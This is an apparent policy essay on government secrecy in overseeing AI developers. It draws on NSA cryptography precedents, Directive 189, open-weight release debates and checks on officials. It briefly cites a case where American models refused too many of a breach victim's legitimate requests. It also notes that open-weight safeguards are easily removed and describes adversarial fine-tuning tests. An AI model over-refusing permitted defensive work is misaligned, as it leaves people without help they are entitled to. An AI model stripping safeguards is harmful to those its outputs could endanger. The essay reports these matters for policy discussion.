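The NSA has been in a similar argument before. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system based on the idea. Until then the NSA had dominated advanced cryptography in the United States, and good public encryption would make it harder for the agency to read foreign messages.

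In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that presenting cryptography research at an international conference might break arms export rules. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer was less sure that the university could protect students than that it could protect professors, so Hellman presented two of his students' papers for them. The MIT researchers stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while lawyers studied the rules.

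In 1978 the US government used a 1951 law to impose secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors complained publicly. That year, Justice Department lawyers advised that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to restrain private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas.

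The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who was a member, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

Under the scheme, academics could publish over the NSA's objections, and the agency saw many of their results early. The law remained unsettled because no court had decided whether the government could have stopped publication. The feared disaster for American intelligence did not obviously follow, and public cryptography went on to protect most online commerce.

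The scheme worked differently for a company. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, that described two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it online.

Xerox is a better precedent for AI developers than Stanford. A professor who refused the NSA had his university's support and a good constitutional argument, while a company with federal contracts has a lot to lose by refusing. An engineer at a frontier developer also needs the employer's permission to publish, so an official who wants to stop publication only has to persuade the company.

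### National Security Decision Directive 189

By the early 1980s the Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. In August 1982 its objections led authors to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that very little of the technology the Soviet Union had obtained came from universities and open scientific exchange, and recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

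President Reagan largely accepted this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at universities and laboratories, agencies are to use classification, and they should decide whether it is needed before awarding the money. They may not restrict such research in other ways unless a statute provides for it. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

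Under the directive, officials can restrict research only by classifying it, following written procedures and on the authority of someone empowered to do so. They may not create a vague middle category in which scientists have to guess what they may say.

The directive covers federally funded research that scientists ordinarily publish, and it expressly excludes proprietary work. Most AI research falls outside it because companies fund the research themselves and usually keep the results secret. The government also cannot simply classify a company's training method. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, although a separate law covers nuclear weapons data wherever they originate. The directive's exception for statutes also allows export controls, which officials used against Anthropic's models.

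In both precedents, someone wanted to publish and the government objected. But managers at AI companies often want secrecy for commercial reasons before any official asks for it, so security rules may not reduce publication by much. The work most at risk is safety research that companies would otherwise willingly share, such as methods for detecting a sabotaged model. A security agreement could exempt that research by default and give officials a short, fixed period to object to particular details.

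### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes how Meta kept its Muse Spark model proprietary from April 2026 and then released an open-weight version. Until the release, Meta had the same reason as any developer to guard the weights. A saboteur could also have done unusual damage just before the release, because thousands of people were about to download the weights. After the release, users can check that their copy is genuine by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published.

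Meta could still have much to protect, including its training methods, data and next model. An intruder would look for these on many of the same computers. An open-weight developer can spend less on guarding finished models, but it needs roughly the same counterintelligence support as a closed one.

The White House's review framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It is odd to exempt open models, which nobody can recall, when closed models, which their developers can switch off, may get a 30-day review. Part of the reason may be that voluntary review cannot reach the main open-weight developers. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

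### Should developers publish weights?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models but left the decision to developers. National Cyber Director Cairncross went further in August 2026, calling open source "vital" to spreading America's vision for AI, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

Supporters of open release say it lets a hospital or bank run a model on its own computers, and that competition between hosting companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Users are also safer from sudden loss of access, such as the one after the export controls on Anthropic. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic senators, describes a security case in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network, and the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because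 American ones refused too many of its requests.

Many supporters also point to China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers antitrust protection to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions, which could harm innovation and liberty, are currently a bigger danger than the models.

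The case for restriction starts from the fact that publication is permanent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and argues that export controls can still work only at certain chokepoints. Hedlin acknowledges that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. Hedlin also cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

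Developers can test for this danger before they publish a model's weights. Before releasing open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test because it imitates what an attacker would do with the weights, though a far more capable model might well fail it.

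The value of blocking a model's release depends on what people can already download. Blocking an American model does little good if a Chinese model with the same abilities is online, since criminals will use that one. It could do a lot of good if the American model would be the first to have a dangerous ability, although on the British estimate the benefit might last only the months until other open developers caught up. That delay would still be useful if software companies used it to repair flaws. The Manhattan Institute's plan fits this reasoning fairly well, if the evaluators can delay a release and the schedule does not pressure them to approve it.

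### The objection to secret oversight

The government could leave every paper and every open model alone and still be too secretive about its own conduct. Critics from left and right have objected to this, and together their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot contest rules that they cannot read.
2. Agencies with intelligence missions may use their access to see users' data or influence what models say.
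3. The companies that take part get a private channel to officials, which their competitors and the public do not have.
4. Secret oversight therefore gives a few officials and companies power that nobody else can correct.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies that saw the final framework in August could not scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. A developer that could not produce a rule would find it hard to show that an official had broken it. Secrecy can also defeat the government's purpose. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

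The second premise combines two fears. One is that an NSA team testing a developer's network might read customers' conversations. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting foreign targets' messages from Google, Microsoft and other companies, and that it incidentally collected some Americans' messages too. The agency did this under legal orders and would not need a security partnership to do it again. A partnership would add the danger that a team already inside the network could see data without an order. No public evidence shows that this has happened at an AI developer. A security monitor does not need customers' conversations, so an agreement could ban access to them with almost no effect on the monitor's work.

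The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the 2024 memorandum came with a detailed framework for protecting rights, including a list of prohibited uses, and that President Trump's memorandum has no equivalent. EPIC also objects that Trump's memorandum mentions the privacy of American citizens, although noncitizens in the country have rights too. These criticisms are mainly about how agencies use AI, so they only indirectly concern security help for developers.

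The other fear is that officials will change the models. The NSA has probably weakened a security standard before. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator designed by the NSA, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had built in a way to predict its output. NIST withdrew its recommendation the following year. Officials might also ask for changes to an AI model's answers. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with reasonable safety requests and end with limits on speech. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials secretly making demands about content as a condition of release. Neither gives an example of such a demand, so the concern about content is plausible but unproven.

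OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately commented on a draft of the framework before it was final, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the June order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Under ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft and must consider everyone's comments. The article suggests that large companies may prefer the current arrangement because they can shape it and smaller competitors cannot. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups made a similar complaint on behalf of small and open-source developers.

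Early access to a model is also valuable, and someone has to choose who gets it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names one political party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the other's. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the White House in October about industry's influence on the framework. Private contact between companies and the government can be legitimate. For example, a company that has just discovered a theft should be able to call the FBI without telling its competitors. But using private contact to write general rules is a problem.

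### The government's replies

Cairncross argues that formal regulation would "strangle" the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of completion. He wants a flexible structure in which companies and officials share information and adapt to each incident. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. Asked about secrecy, the official said the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

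In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist partly defends the government's secrecy. He accepts that nobody would trust a secret method of approving medicines, but thinks the government does not yet have much of a safety test to hide. He sees early access mainly as a way to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it with hacking and defence and is worth keeping private.

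These replies support keeping the tests secret, but not the timetable, the possible outcomes or the names of the agencies that decide. If rules go out of date quickly, officials can post a new version online. The order also does not classify the framework, yet outsiders cannot read it, which puts it in the middle category that Directive 189 tried to rule out for research.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes how officials could publish the criteria for reviewing AI models while keeping their assessment methods secret. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so companies could work out their duties without knowing how the government made its assessments. She would similarly publish the types of capability that trigger a review, set a time limit after which the developer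 could release the model, and require written reasons and a way to appeal. Developers might build models that fall just short of a published threshold, so officials would also need the power to review models below it.

### Testing the checks

A hypothetical case shows how well the existing checks on officials might work. During a 30-day review, an official privately asks a developer to make its model refuse questions about a failed military operation, and hints that the review will then end sooner. The classified benchmark measures hacking, which is unrelated to the request. The developer makes the change and releases the model a week early.

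**Courts** could help if the developer sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held in 2024 that officials may not use threats against companies to suppress speech, though it has not decided how far a model's answers count as speech. But this developer got what it wanted, so it will not sue. If the threat had been an export control, a 2018 law would also have blocked most ordinary legal challenges, leaving mainly constitutional ones. The model's users cannot sue over a change they don't know about. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that it would affect them. That June Snowden leaked an order for the phone records of Verizon customers, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the phone-records programme unlawful. The bigger obstacle is often finding someone who knows enough to bring a case, since judges can read classified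 evidence in private.

**Congress** can read the benchmark through its intelligence committees, and a committee can subpoena officials if the majority agrees. Letters from individual members are much weaker. On 3 August, the five senators asked who could change or restrict a model, under what legal authority, and how officials record the changes they request, including informal requests. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, but no public answer seems to have appeared. Even members who know a secret may be unable to discuss it publicly. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so because the information was secret.

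**Inspectors general**, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are better placed to find the request. The NSA's inspector general can read the benchmark, question the reviewer and examine his notes. But according to Axios, officials from various parts of the administration take part in reviews, and White House offices have no inspector general. CNA reported a plan to move Commerce Department testers to the White House, which may put them beyond their inspector general's reach. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

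**Published summaries** would at least help outsiders know where to look. The intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on secret surveillance. They reported nearly 270,000 foreign targets in 2023 under the law that the NSA used to collect messages from technology companies. De Mooy wants annual figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcome. The figures could also show whether officials had asked for changes. With so few frontier models, readers could often guess which one a figure described, but the harm would be small. OpenAI's chief executive has already said that the company submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. However, an official who made an improper request might not record it.

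**Whistleblowers** matter most in this case, because the engineer who changed the model knows about the request. An NSA employee who knew of it could take a classified complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and can forward it for delivery to the intelligence committees. The employee has some protection from retaliation but usually cannot go to court to enforce it. The engineer has less protection, because no general federal law covers AI company staff who report such things, and the dismissals at OpenAI have probably discouraged reporting. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report dangers, illegal conduct or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, but it does not seem to have become law.

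| Check | Can it compare an official's conduct with a classified standard? | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes, in private | Someone affected who knows about the conduct and is willing to sue |
| Congress | Yes, through cleared committees | A tip, and a majority willing to investigate |
| Inspectors general | Yes, within their own agency | A tip or a written record, and enough independence |
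| Published summaries | No, but they can reveal unusual decisions | A rule that makes officials publish them |
| Whistleblowers | Only if they have seen the standard | Legal protection, and someone cleared to receive the complaint |

When the standard is classified, inspectors general and the intelligence committees are the most useful checks, because they can read it without waiting for a lawsuit. They are most likely to learn of a problem from a company employee, so every security agreement could name an inspector general whom staff may contact without their employer's permission, even about classified matters. It could also require officials to put any request to change a model in writing, so that an engineer who reports one has a document to show.
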